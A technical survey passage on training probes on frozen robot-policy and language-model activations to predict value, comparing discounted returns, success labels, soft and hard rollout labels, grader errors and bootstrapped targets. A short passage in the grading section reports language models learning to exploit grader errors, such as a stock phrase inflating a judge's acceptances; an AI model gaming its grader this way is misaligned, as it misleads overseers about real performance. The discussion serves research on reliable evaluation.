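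Restarts also help with ranking because they let us compare several candidate actions from the same state. Ordinary recordings contain only one action per decision, so any comparison between actions A and B comes from different situations, some easier than others. If rollouts are limited, a pooling probe is therefore likely to learn more about ranking from one rollout each of more candidates at more decisions than from many rollouts of the same candidate.

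### Many labels from one episode

The pooling formula assumes independent labels, but all the states in an episode share one outcome. Zhang and colleagues' robot data has about 223 frames per episode, so the effective number of labels for estimating the chance of success is much closer to the number of episodes (1,400) than to the number of frames.

Repeating one ending at every step also affects what a model learns about changes within an episode. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied this in critics, the value models that some reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the policy. If all T states in an episode have the label R and the critic's predictions are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, then

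(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within an episode, even when it is correct. Suppose a language model has a 90% chance of solving a problem, makes a mistake that cuts the chance to 20%, and fails. The accurate predictions, 0.9 and 0.2, have an average squared error of 0.425 on this episode, while predicting 0.2 twice gives 0.04. The accurate predictions have lower error only when averaged over many episodes, because most episodes that pass through the first state succeed. With unlimited data, the best prediction is still the true value.

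Li, Yan and colleagues took 64 responses to maths problems and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points along every response. The measured values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved. They then trained the critic on only three widely spaced points per response, plus a fourth near the end of long ones. Its error on value changes within a response fell by 36% at 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with this critic averaged 45.6% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for standard training. Using three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, so labelling fewer states was not enough by itself.

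Only part of this applies to frozen probes. The penalty on variation comes from the labels, so it affects a probe trained on repeated outcomes in the same way. But Li, Yan and colleagues also blame near-identical training updates from neighbouring tokens, which don't occur in ridge regression because it computes its weights directly. A probe with flat predictions would be a serious handicap in the robot setting, where the candidates lead to states only a few movements apart.

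Discounted labels rise towards 1 over a successful episode, but the rise depends only on how many steps remain, so it doesn't show where the robot's chance of success changed.

### How discounting changes the order

Discounted returns combine the chance of success with the time it takes. Suppose one candidate has a 90% chance of succeeding in 120 steps, and another has a 50% chance of succeeding in 30. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.27, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.37. The probe should rank the second candidate higher, even though it fails five times as often.

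The ranking depends on the ratio of the success rates and the difference in time. At γ = 0.99, a candidate with a 90% success rate ranks below one with a 50% rate if it is more than 58 steps slower. When A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, A ranks below B if it takes 19 extra steps. In the 90% and 50% example, where the difference is 90 steps, the more reliable candidate ranks first only if γ is above about 0.9935.

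The faster candidate does have a higher discounted return, so ranking it higher is not an estimation error. It is a mistake, though, when the experimenter cares only whether the task gets done. A small γ suits tasks where finishing later is worse, but a γ copied from another project can reverse rankings in a way that more data will not correct.

Discounting also makes early decisions matter less in the regression. If A and B both finish 200 steps later, their gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.013. The noise in the labels shrinks by the same factor, so ordering A and B from their own returns still takes the same number of rollouts. But learning the gap reduces the squared error less than 2% as much as it would at the last step, so a probe with a penalty on large weights may not learn it.

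### Evidence from a frozen robot policy

The most detailed test of this target on frozen activations is the robot study by Zhang and colleagues. They chose Monte Carlo returns, discounted at γ = 0.99, over bootstrapped targets because returns need no separate value network and avoid the instability that can arise when a model trains on its own estimates. In this study, those estimates would have come from features not trained to give consistent predictions. Zhang and colleagues accepted noisier labels in exchange. They did not train a bootstrapped probe for comparison, so the study does not show which target works better.

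Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of several robot policies and to other inputs. They tested each probe on new episodes of its training tasks and on tasks left out of training.

| Input to the probe | R², new episodes of seen tasks | R², unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
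| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection (no learned features) | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own joint and position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the episode completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pi0.5 and OpenVLA clearly contain information about the return that a clock or a task label does not. But much of this information is also available without a policy. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not trained to control robots, predict the return almost as well, and a random projection reaches about three quarters of Pi0.5's R² on seen tasks. Each figure is for the best layer or feature in its family, which slightly favours models with many layers to choose from.

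The fit does not always carry over to new tasks. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, a probe on Pi0.5's vision features had an R² of 0.87 on seen tasks and −0.85 on unseen ones, which is worse than always predicting the average. Its rank correlation on the unseen tasks was still slightly positive, at 0.11.

To rule out task and elapsed time as explanations, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The probe on Pi0.5 gave the higher score to the frame with the higher label in 94.22% of 4,605 pairs. When they randomly swapped which frame counted as higher, the figure was 50.05%. Repeating the unswapped test with two layers and five random seeds gave 89.6% to 94.2%.

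The 94% figure comes from an easier problem than ranking candidate actions. The test kept only pairs whose labels differed by at least 0.20. A frame from a successful episode can therefore be paired with one from a failed episode, labelled 0, only if success is at most 160 steps away, because 0.99¹⁶¹ is below 0.20. This excludes pairs further from success, where the hidden states probably give fewer clues. The two frames also come from different episodes, which may have diverged long before, whereas the candidates at one decision start from the same state and differ by five movements.

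The online experiment did test the probe on such candidates. The table repeats the success rates given earlier, adds those for the drawer task, and shows how much extra computing time guided selection needed for each additional success over random choice.

| Task | Episodes per method | Ordinary decoding | Random pick | Guided selection | Extra time per added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 39 minutes |
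| Bottle on wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 47 minutes |
| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% | 185 minutes |

Guided selection's gain over random choice is unlikely to be due to chance for the plate (p = 0.003) and, less clearly, for the wine rack (p = 0.026). In a balanced run of 450 episodes per method across all three tasks, guided selection succeeded 42.4% of the time and random choice 36.9%, a borderline difference (p = 0.061). For the drawer, the gain was 16 points in an earlier pilot of 50 episodes but only two in the larger run.

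Guided selection also used the simulator's completion check and reward. None of the three methods compared used both without the probe, so the comparison can't isolate the probe's contribution. The study therefore gives good evidence that activations from a frozen robot policy predict discounted returns, but weaker evidence that those predictions improve the choice of action.

### V-VLAPS: the same target in a tree search

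V-VLAPS tests a similar probe against a baseline that already uses the simulator. The baseline, VLAPS, searches through simulated actions based on how heavily Octo weights each action and how often the search has tried each branch. Ren and colleagues add only the probe's prediction for the state each action leads to, so any difference in results should come from the probe.

They recorded Octo acting without search from four of the ten starting positions for each task, and labelled each decision with its discounted return. They then trained the probe, a small nonlinear network with 2.4 million weights, to predict that return from Octo's frozen output vector, using a squared-error loss.

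Most of the labels were 0. In LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks that involve picking out the right object, zeros made up 92.8% of 60,695 examples. A probe trained on these might predict 0 almost everywhere, so Ren and colleagues randomly discarded examples with labels below 0.1 until they made up half of the data. For LIBERO-Object, this meant keeping about one in 13 of those examples.

This rebalancing changes what the probe estimates. If the experimenter keeps a fraction k of the failures, a true success rate of p appears as p/(p + k(1 − p)). At k = 0.077, a state with a 10% success rate appears to have a 59% rate. Candidates keep their order if they all take equally long to succeed, because the formula increases with p. Their order may change if they take different times. Suppose one candidate has a 90% success rate and its delay discounts the return by a factor of 0.5, while another has a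 60% success rate and a factor of 0.7. Their true discounted values are 0.45 and 0.42. After rebalancing, the targets average about 0.50 and 0.67, so the faster candidate now ranks first.

Most of the probe's 3.2-point gain with 1,800 seconds of search came from two of the five task sets. The success rate was 93% with the probe and 87% without it on LIBERO-Object, and 85% with the probe and 81% without it on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. With 100 episodes in each set, differences of this size could be due to chance. The study also has no control with shuffled labels or an untrained probe.

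Ren and colleagues examined three hard object tasks to find out why the probe made no overall difference with 600 seconds of search. The search with the probe failed in 15 episodes, and in 13 of them it ran out of time before choosing a first action. In those 13, the probe's predictions for the available branches all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide the search. The researchers attribute this to the search being far from completion, where every branch has a value near zero.

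Discounting alone probably doesn't explain predictions that low. The sizes of the datasets before and after rebalancing imply that almost every label below 0.1 came from a failed episode, so successful episodes had labels above 0.1 even at their earliest steps. More likely, Octo by itself rarely succeeds from those states. The probe would then be correct about Octo but of little use to the search, which can finish tasks that Octo can't. Ren and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest retraining the probe on episodes from the guided search.

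### Averages and maxima over branches

A tree search produces several continuations from the same state, and an experimenter can combine them into one label. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, compared two ways of doing this with linear probes on frozen language models. Their data were trees of possible conversations in which another language model, acting as a judge, gave every turn s a score r(s) between 0 and 1. With C(s) for the explored turns that directly follow s, the two targets are

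V_mean(s) = r(s) + γ × average of V_mean(s′) over s′ in C(s)

V_max(s) = r(s) + γ × maximum of V_max(s′) over s′ in C(s)

with γ = 0.9, and V(s) = r(s) where a branch ends. The formulas resemble the Bellman equation, but they contain only recorded scores and no predictions from the probe, so both are Monte Carlo targets. If every state has just one continuation, both reduce to the ordinary discounted return.

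The average estimates the expected outcome if the search keeps proposing turns as it did before. Like K restarts, it reduces variance, most of all near the root, where each label combines many branches. If the search abandoned a branch early, the branch's label leaves out whatever might have followed.

The maximum is meant to estimate the expected return when a selector takes the best branch each time. Noise biases it upward because taking the maximum selects for lucky rollouts. Suppose a state has two branches, each with a 50% chance of success, and the experimenter runs one rollout of each. The branches are equally good, so the true value is 0.50 whichever one the selector takes. But there is a 75% chance that at least one rollout succeeds, so the maximum averages 0.75. With two levels of such choices and four rollouts, it averages 0.94, even though no choice affects the chance of success.

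Taking the maximum over branches can reverse a ranking. A state whose two branches both reliably earn 0.60 is labeled 0.60, so it ranks below the state with two coin-flip branches, whose label averages 0.75, even though the reliable state is worth more. States with more explored branches also tend to get higher labels. More data of the same kind won't remove the error, because the average label is itself too high. Averaging more rollouts per branch before taking the maximum would reduce it.

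Jao and Lampinen found little difference between the two as ranking signals. They used each probe to choose which branches of a search to keep, then averaged the highest judge score the search reached over 18 behaviours.

| Model size | Probe trained on the average | Probe trained on the maximum | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.85 | +0.04 ± 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 ± 0.03 |
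| 27 billion | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 ± 0.03 |

Both did better than keeping branches at random, by 0.06 to 0.10. The measure may slightly favour the maximum, since both count only the best score in each search.

Jao and Lampinen suggest three reasons for the similar results. Each state had only two candidate continuations, so the average and the maximum were closely related. A linear probe may be unable to represent the difference between them, and noise in the judge's scores may hide it. More branches would make the two targets differ more but would also increase the maximum's upward error. With eight coin-flip branches and one rollout each, the maximum averages 0.996 for a state worth 0.50.

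## Training on success-or-failure labels

Outcome labels are Monte Carlo returns without discounting. With a single 0-or-1 reward at the end, setting γ = 1 makes the discount γ^(T−1−t) equal 1 at every step, so every state's return equals the episode's result. The earlier points about rollout variance, unfinished episodes and the policy that produced the recordings apply here too. Two candidates with the same chance of success have the same expected label, even if one takes ten times as long.

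Researchers usually change the loss when they train on success-or-failure labels instead of returns. They tend to fit returns with squared error, as Zhang and colleagues did for the robot policy. Because a 0-or-1 label looks like a class, they tend to fit it with a classifier and cross-entropy.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p from some hidden state, and the probe predicts q. The average losses are

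squared error: p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

cross-entropy: −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

As with any return, squared error is smallest when the probe's score q equals the average label p. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so cross-entropy is also smallest at q = p. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the two losses therefore give the same scores and the same ranking.

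A limited probe can't match p everywhere, and squared error and cross-entropy weight its errors differently. Predicting 0.54 when the true chance is 0.50 adds 0.0016 to the squared error, and so does predicting 0.05 when the true chance is 0.01. The same two errors add about 0.003 and 0.025 to the cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy therefore favors accuracy near 0 and 1, if necessary at the expense of accuracy for probabilities in between.

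The usual classifier, logistic regression, also differs from a linear probe in that each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), rather than to the probability. It predicts q = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This difference can change how candidates are ranked. Suppose that a firm grip raises the success rate from 1% to 5% on a hard task, that a clear path raises it from 50% to 60% on a moderate task, and that both probes can tell the tasks apart. The linear probe gives the grip a weight of 0.04 and the path a weight of 0.10, while the logistic probe gives them 1.65 and 0.41. If one candidate in a new decision has a firm grip and another has a clear path, the linear probe ranks the path higher and the logistic probe ranks the grip higher. Neither ranking is right in general, because the two features never appeared in the same task in the recordings.

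Squared error works less well with a sigmoid output. Its slope with respect to w·h + b is 2(q − p)q(1 − q), which is close to zero when the probe is confidently wrong. The slope of cross-entropy is q − p, which is largest in magnitude in that case.

### Three meanings of a label of 1

A label of 1 at some point in a language model's reasoning may mean that the final answer will be correct, that the answer reached so far is correct, or that the current step is correct. These labels can differ when the model makes a mistake it usually recovers from, because the step is wrong but the final answer will usually be right.

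Suppose a model is partway through a maths problem and has three possible continuations, A, B and C. A contains a mistake and gives a wrong answer, but the model nearly always checks its work and finds the mistake. B's reasoning is sound and its answer is right, but the model sometimes abandons that answer later. C contains two mistakes that happen to cancel, so its answer is right, but the mistakes often lead to errors later.

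| Continuation | Chance that the final answer is correct | Is the answer so far correct? | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

Labels on the final answer rank the flawed continuation A first. Labels on the current answer tie B and C for first, with A last. Labels on the step rank B first, with A and C tied behind it. None of the columns contains label noise. If the model will carry on reasoning, the final-answer label is the one to maximise. The current-answer label matters if a selector will stop the model and return what it has, and the step label matters if someone needs a valid derivation.

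*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) distinguishes two of these, using "reward" labels for the correctness of a step and "value" labels for the prospects of a partial solution. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) probe a model for the correctness of its steps and use the result to choose which step to continue from. In the table above, that method would pick B.

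An experiment can also switch from one meaning to another by accident. Kirin originally cut each solution at its "final answer" line to test whether a probe could forecast the answer. A later audit found that 56% of the 1,557 readable answers to one set of logic questions had stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one. (The 48-token test described earlier avoids this.) The GSM8K labels had a different problem, because many of the zeros marked answers that had run out of tokens. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of all answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of readable answers were correct. Labeling a cut-off answer as a failure is right if the deployed model has the same limit, but it adds label noise if the probe is supposed to measure correctness.

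### A probe for the current answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's current answer is correct. Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so a single solution can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues split each solution into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbour that had one. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and labelled it 1 if it matched the true answer and 0 if it didn't.

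The probe's input was the frozen model's last-layer hidden state at the end of the chunk. The search over settings included probes with one hidden layer and linear probes, and many of the selected probes were linear. The tests covered six models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three maths datasets and one dataset of logic puzzles.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1 on data like the training data. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of being correct and the share of answers that were correct, with answers grouped by predicted chance. However, the probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.67 on the logic puzzles, and three of the 24 calibration errors were above 0.10, with a maximum of 0.14. The AUROCs also pool answers to different problems, so differences in difficulty between problems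 may account for part of them.

A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the Llama probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.10. The probe trained on logic puzzles had a similar AUROC, 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31, and its predicted share of correct answers was far off.

That would be harmless for choosing among candidates at one decision. It matters for early exit, in which the model stops at the first answer whose score passes a fixed threshold. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried this with the Llama model on the MATH benchmark:

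| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers using similar compute. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, but the label suits this use well because the probe scores the answer the user gets.

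Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model reached it, by giving the paragraphs before each answer that answer's label. The probe was 65% accurate when a tenth of the chunk was complete, 69% at the halfway mark and 74% at 95%, compared with a peak of 79%. However, it predicts only whether the next answer will be correct, and the model may later replace that answer.

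Probes are less reliable when applied further from an answer. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of probe to decide, before any reasoning, whether a model should reason at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe cut token use on GSM8K by 17.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it cut token use by only 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. They found that methods based on internal states mostly did better than prompting the model for its confidence, but were unstable across models and tasks.

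### Probes for the final outcome

*Internal Value Functions* (2025) uses hidden states to predict the quantity in the first column of the table, how likely a partial line of reasoning is to end in the correct answer. The abstract reports results comparable to or better than those of separate process reward models (models that score reasoning step by step), with much less computation. It doesn't specify the training labels. Single outcomes, averages over several rollouts and bootstrapped targets can all train a probe for this quantity, so the result can't be counted as evidence for any one of them.

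Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use explicit success-or-failure labels in *Hidden States as Early Signals*. They sampled 64 solutions per problem for a set of competition problems, checked the final answers by rule, and kept 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions. They labeled every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of an incorrect one 0, then trained a small network to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of each step.

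The system generates 64 solutions to a problem in parallel. Whenever GPU memory fills up, it drops the solution whose steps have the lowest average score so far. The surviving solutions then vote on the answer, weighted by their scores. This is a real test of ranking because the solutions all belong to the same problem. On the HMMT maths competition, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a plain majority vote over all 64 solutions, and took 856 seconds per problem instead of 2,055. A method that stops solutions with low token confidence reached 62.5% in 1,313 seconds. On AIME, that method was more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.3%. The two systems differ in when they drop solutions as well as how they score them, so the probe is responsible for only part of the gains.

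Averaging the scores over steps is debatable. If each score estimates the chance of success, the latest one already reflects the earlier steps, and an average falls slowly when a promising solution goes wrong. Liang and colleagues preferred the average because it is less sensitive to noise in a single step.

### Grading errors and the order of candidates

All these labels depend on a grader, which may be a string match, a set of unit tests or another language model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such graders and describe their errors with two rates. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of failures that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of successes that it rejects. If these rates are the same for every candidate, a candidate with a true success rate of p gets an average label of

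ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × p

With 5% false positives and 15% false negatives, A's 0.60 becomes 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53, and B's 0.50 becomes 0.45. A still ranks above B, as it would with any false positive and false negative rates that sum to less than 1. As with the random flips described earlier, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so ordering A and B correctly 95% of the time from their own rollouts takes about 210 rollouts each instead of 133.

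If the grader accepts no failures but misses 30% of A's successes and none of B's, A's average label is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, while B's is still 0.50. Training on more rollouts then only makes the probe more likely to wrongly rank B above A. In this example, A's average label falls below B's once the grader misses more than a sixth of A's successes.

Real graders accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. In the studies Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based graders for maths rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based grader had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model grader had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If the language-model grader's error rates were the same for all candidates, they would halve every action gap.

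A grader's verdict often differs from whether the answer is correct. Four configurations of common maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers in rewritten form. If A tends to end in a fraction and B in a decimal, a grader that handles only decimals produces the reversal described above. Language-model graders can instead accept wrong answers. A bare symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate of one 70-billion-parameter model to 80.6%. A probe trained on that model's verdicts could learn to give the phrase a high value.

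Grading errors that vary with problem difficulty matter less for ranking. One grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Candidates at one decision share a problem, so these errors mostly narrow the gaps between candidates on hard problems and leave their order unchanged.

Knowing the average error rates is not enough to correct a reversed order. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects the observed reward for known error rates, which amounts to solving the formula above for p. This turns 0.53 and 0.45 back into 0.60 and 0.50. But with one pair of rates for all candidates, the correction is an increasing function, so it never changes which candidate ranks first. To put A back ahead in the 30% example, the experimenter would need to know A's own miss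 rate.

Most of the surveyed evidence concerns language models trained on the grader's verdicts, which can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) rewarded wrong numerical answers that fell within an interval around the true one, then halved the interval to cover only one side. The grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training with the halved interval, but the trained models ended up worse, apparently because the errors all pushed in the same direction. A frozen probe leaves its policy unchanged, so the policy can't learn to exploit the grader's errors in this way. However, picking the top-scoring candidate still favours whatever the grader over-rewards, and this effect grows with the number of candidates.

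### Hard and soft labels from several rollouts

An experimenter who runs K rollouts from one state can label the state with the fraction that succeed (a soft label) or threshold that fraction to get a 0 or 1 (a hard label). *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the common hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds.

Cross-entropy works with soft labels without modification. Its value for a soft label of 5/8 equals its average over five 1s and three 0s, so the probe can learn as much from the share of successes as from the separate outcomes. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on soft labels with cross-entropy, while *SCOPE* (2025) uses squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones. *From Static to Dynamic* also states that labels near 0.5 affect the model more weakly. The strength of the effect depends on the difference between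 the prediction and the label, so this is true early in training, when predictions are also near 0.5. Later, a state with a label of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.9 gets a strong correction.

A threshold discards information, and how much it discards depends on where the true values lie. With eight rollouts, the average labels are:

| True chance of success | Soft label | 1 if any of 8 succeeds | 1 if at least 4 of 8 succeed |
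|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 (B) | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 (A) | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the any-success rule, the gap between A and B falls from 0.10 to 0.003, and both get a label of 1 in 99.5% of cases. The rule works well for distinguishing a nearly hopeless state from a poor one. Requiring at least four successes separates A from B but leaves almost no gap between states with success rates of 0.05 and 0.10.

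The values in each hard column rise with the true chance of success, but thresholding happens before the probe averages over situations it can't tell apart, which can change how candidates rank. Suppose candidate C always leads to states worth 0.10, while D leads half the time to states worth 0 and half the time to states worth 0.30. D is better because its average is 0.15. But the any-success labels average 0.57 for C and 0.47 for D, so C ranks first however large the dataset is.

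Simulations in *Learning with Confidence* (2024) support soft labels in a simpler setting. Classifiers trained on class probabilities recovered the true parameters of the data more closely than classifiers trained on hard classes, at every sample size. However, the simulations used exact probabilities, whereas eight rollouts give only a rough estimate.

### Rollout labels, model judges and human annotators

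The best-known comparison of label sources seems to be evidence for hard labels and against rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) finetuned whole 7-billion-parameter models to score the steps of maths solutions. One model was trained on labels from eight rollouts per step, another on a 72-billion-parameter language model's judgements of the steps in the same solutions, and a third on a smaller public dataset labelled by human annotators.

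The researchers tested each model in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the model chose one of eight solutions, and they measured how often the chosen solution had the correct final answer. In ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines the model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones.

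| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (own data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, though that set had less than a third as many examples as the larger rollout set. Rollout labels on the researchers' own data were best by a small margin for choosing a solution with the right answer. None of the four matched the 66.2% scored by a simple majority vote over the eight solutions.

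Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the split to what the labels measure. Rollouts estimate whether the model will eventually reach a correct answer, which it can do from a wrong step, just as it can reach a wrong answer from a correct one. People checked solutions with correct answers for the study, and the share with flawed reasoning was higher on harder problems. *SCAN*, another study of process reward models, also finds that rollout labels both overstate and understate the correctness of steps. These are errors only if the label is meant to describe the step. The same labels may be accurate as estimates of value, and the best-of-8 column is the better guide for a value probe.

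Even that column probably understates how well the rollout labels work. The selection method multiplied the scores of all the steps in a solution, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. Chances of eventual success are not independent, and multiplying them penalises long solutions: a solution with five steps, each scored at a 90% chance of eventual success, would get 0.59. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used only the last step's score, the models trained on rollouts did significantly better, while the other models did worse.

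The same distinction explains their advice on thresholds. With three million rollout-labelled examples, hard and soft labels performed about equally. When the researchers kept only the half on which rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the first error, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones. The best rule for hard labels was to count a step as correct if any rollout succeeded, and performance fell as the threshold rose from 1/8 to 7/8. This rule is reasonable for step correctness, since a sound step on a hard problem may lead to success only one time in eight and should still be labelled 1. For a value probe, the same rule would erase the difference between A and B.

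*GenPRM* (2025) argues that many wrong steps pass the any-success rule. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, then applies a threshold to the ratio. All candidates at one decision share a starting state, so the division can't change their order, but the threshold can create ties.

### When nearly every episode ends the same way

A probe has few failures to learn from when the policy is strong, and few successes when it is weak. In data from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the share of correct intermediate answers ranged from 21% for the smallest model on logic puzzles to 84% for larger models on school maths.

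Ranking is hard when the share of successes is close to 0 or 1. If A succeeds 98% of the time and B 96%, A fails half as often, but the gap is only 0.02, and ordering the two correctly 95% of the time takes about 390 rollouts each. With eight rollouts after A, all eight succeed in 85% of cases. At an average success rate of 97%, a thousand episodes contain perhaps 30 failures, and the probe has to learn what goes wrong from those alone. Always predicting success is already 97% accurate, so a penalty on large weights can easily suppress the little that the probe learns from the failures.

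The standard response is to reweight the loss. Counting each success α times as much as a failure multiplies the predicted odds of success, q/(1 − q), by α. Ren and colleagues introduced the same distortion by discarding failures. With 90% successes, giving both classes equal total weight means α = 1/9, and a state with a true chance of 0.90 gets a score of 0.50. A and B, whose true chances are 0.60 and 0.50, get 0.14 and 0.10. Reweighting preserves the order of the scores but makes them miscalibrated, so an early-exit rule with a threshold of 0.85 would not trigger until the true chance reached 0.98. The experimenter can undo the shift by subtracting ln α from the predicted log-odds.

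Zhang, Chen and colleagues reweighted in this way and still found mostly low calibration errors. However, their loss also included a multiplier chosen by search, which could have cancelled much of the reweighting. Liang and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions, then gave successful steps extra weight because incorrect solutions tend to have more steps. Their scores therefore don't reflect the natural success rate. Only the order of the scores matters for dropping the lowest-scoring solution, but the final weighted vote also depends on their sizes.

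For a limited probe, reweighting can also change the order, because it changes which states the probe fits best. Upweighting rare failures makes the probe fit the situations where they occur more closely, which may help if those are the decisions where candidates differ. Counting 30 failures 32 times each adds no new information, and it also increases the influence of any grading error among them.

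Choosing different states to label can help more. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a measure of how much a model learns from a labelled step. It is proportional to q(1 − q)(1 − 4η), where q is the chance of a positive label and η is the rate of label noise. With equal noise, a state where half the rollouts succeed scores about 13 times as high as one where 98% do. An experimenter with a limited number of rollouts can run a few from many states, find the states with mixed results, and use the remaining rollouts on the candidate actions available there.

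## Training on bootstrapped temporal-difference targets

A bootstrapped target replaces most of the rollout with the probe's own prediction for a later state. This removes much of the randomness of a single rollout, but the label then includes any error in that prediction.

### Building the targets

The simplest version, TD(0), uses stored transitions, each consisting of a hidden state h(sₜ), the reward rₜ₊₁ and the next hidden state h(sₜ₊₁). The policy is frozen, so the experimenter computes the hidden states once and only the labels change.

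1. Start with any probe f, such as one that predicts 0 everywhere.
2. Label each state yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γf(h(sₜ₊₁)). The last state of an episode has no successor, so its label is the final reward alone.
3. Hold the labels fixed and fit f to them with squared error.
4. Recompute the labels with the new f, and repeat until the predictions stop changing.

If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the first pass provides information only about final states. Each later pass carries that information back one step, or further if earlier states have similar activations, so a 200-step episode takes up to 200 passes.

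An n-step target moves information back faster by using n real rewards before the prediction:

yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿf(h(sₜ₊ₙ))

A λ-weighted target averages the targets for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. One backward pass through the episode computes it:

yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[(1 − λ)f(h(sₜ₊₁)) + λyₜ₊₁]

Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. The table applies these formulas to the first states after A and B in the robot example, with γ = 0.9 and the same half-trained probe as before. The probe predicts 0.50 and 0.70 for the next two states after A, and 0.40 and 0.20 for the next two after B.

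| Target | After A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0.090 |
| Two-step | 0.567 | 0.162 | 0.405 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.221 | 0.349 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.810 | 0 | 0.810 |

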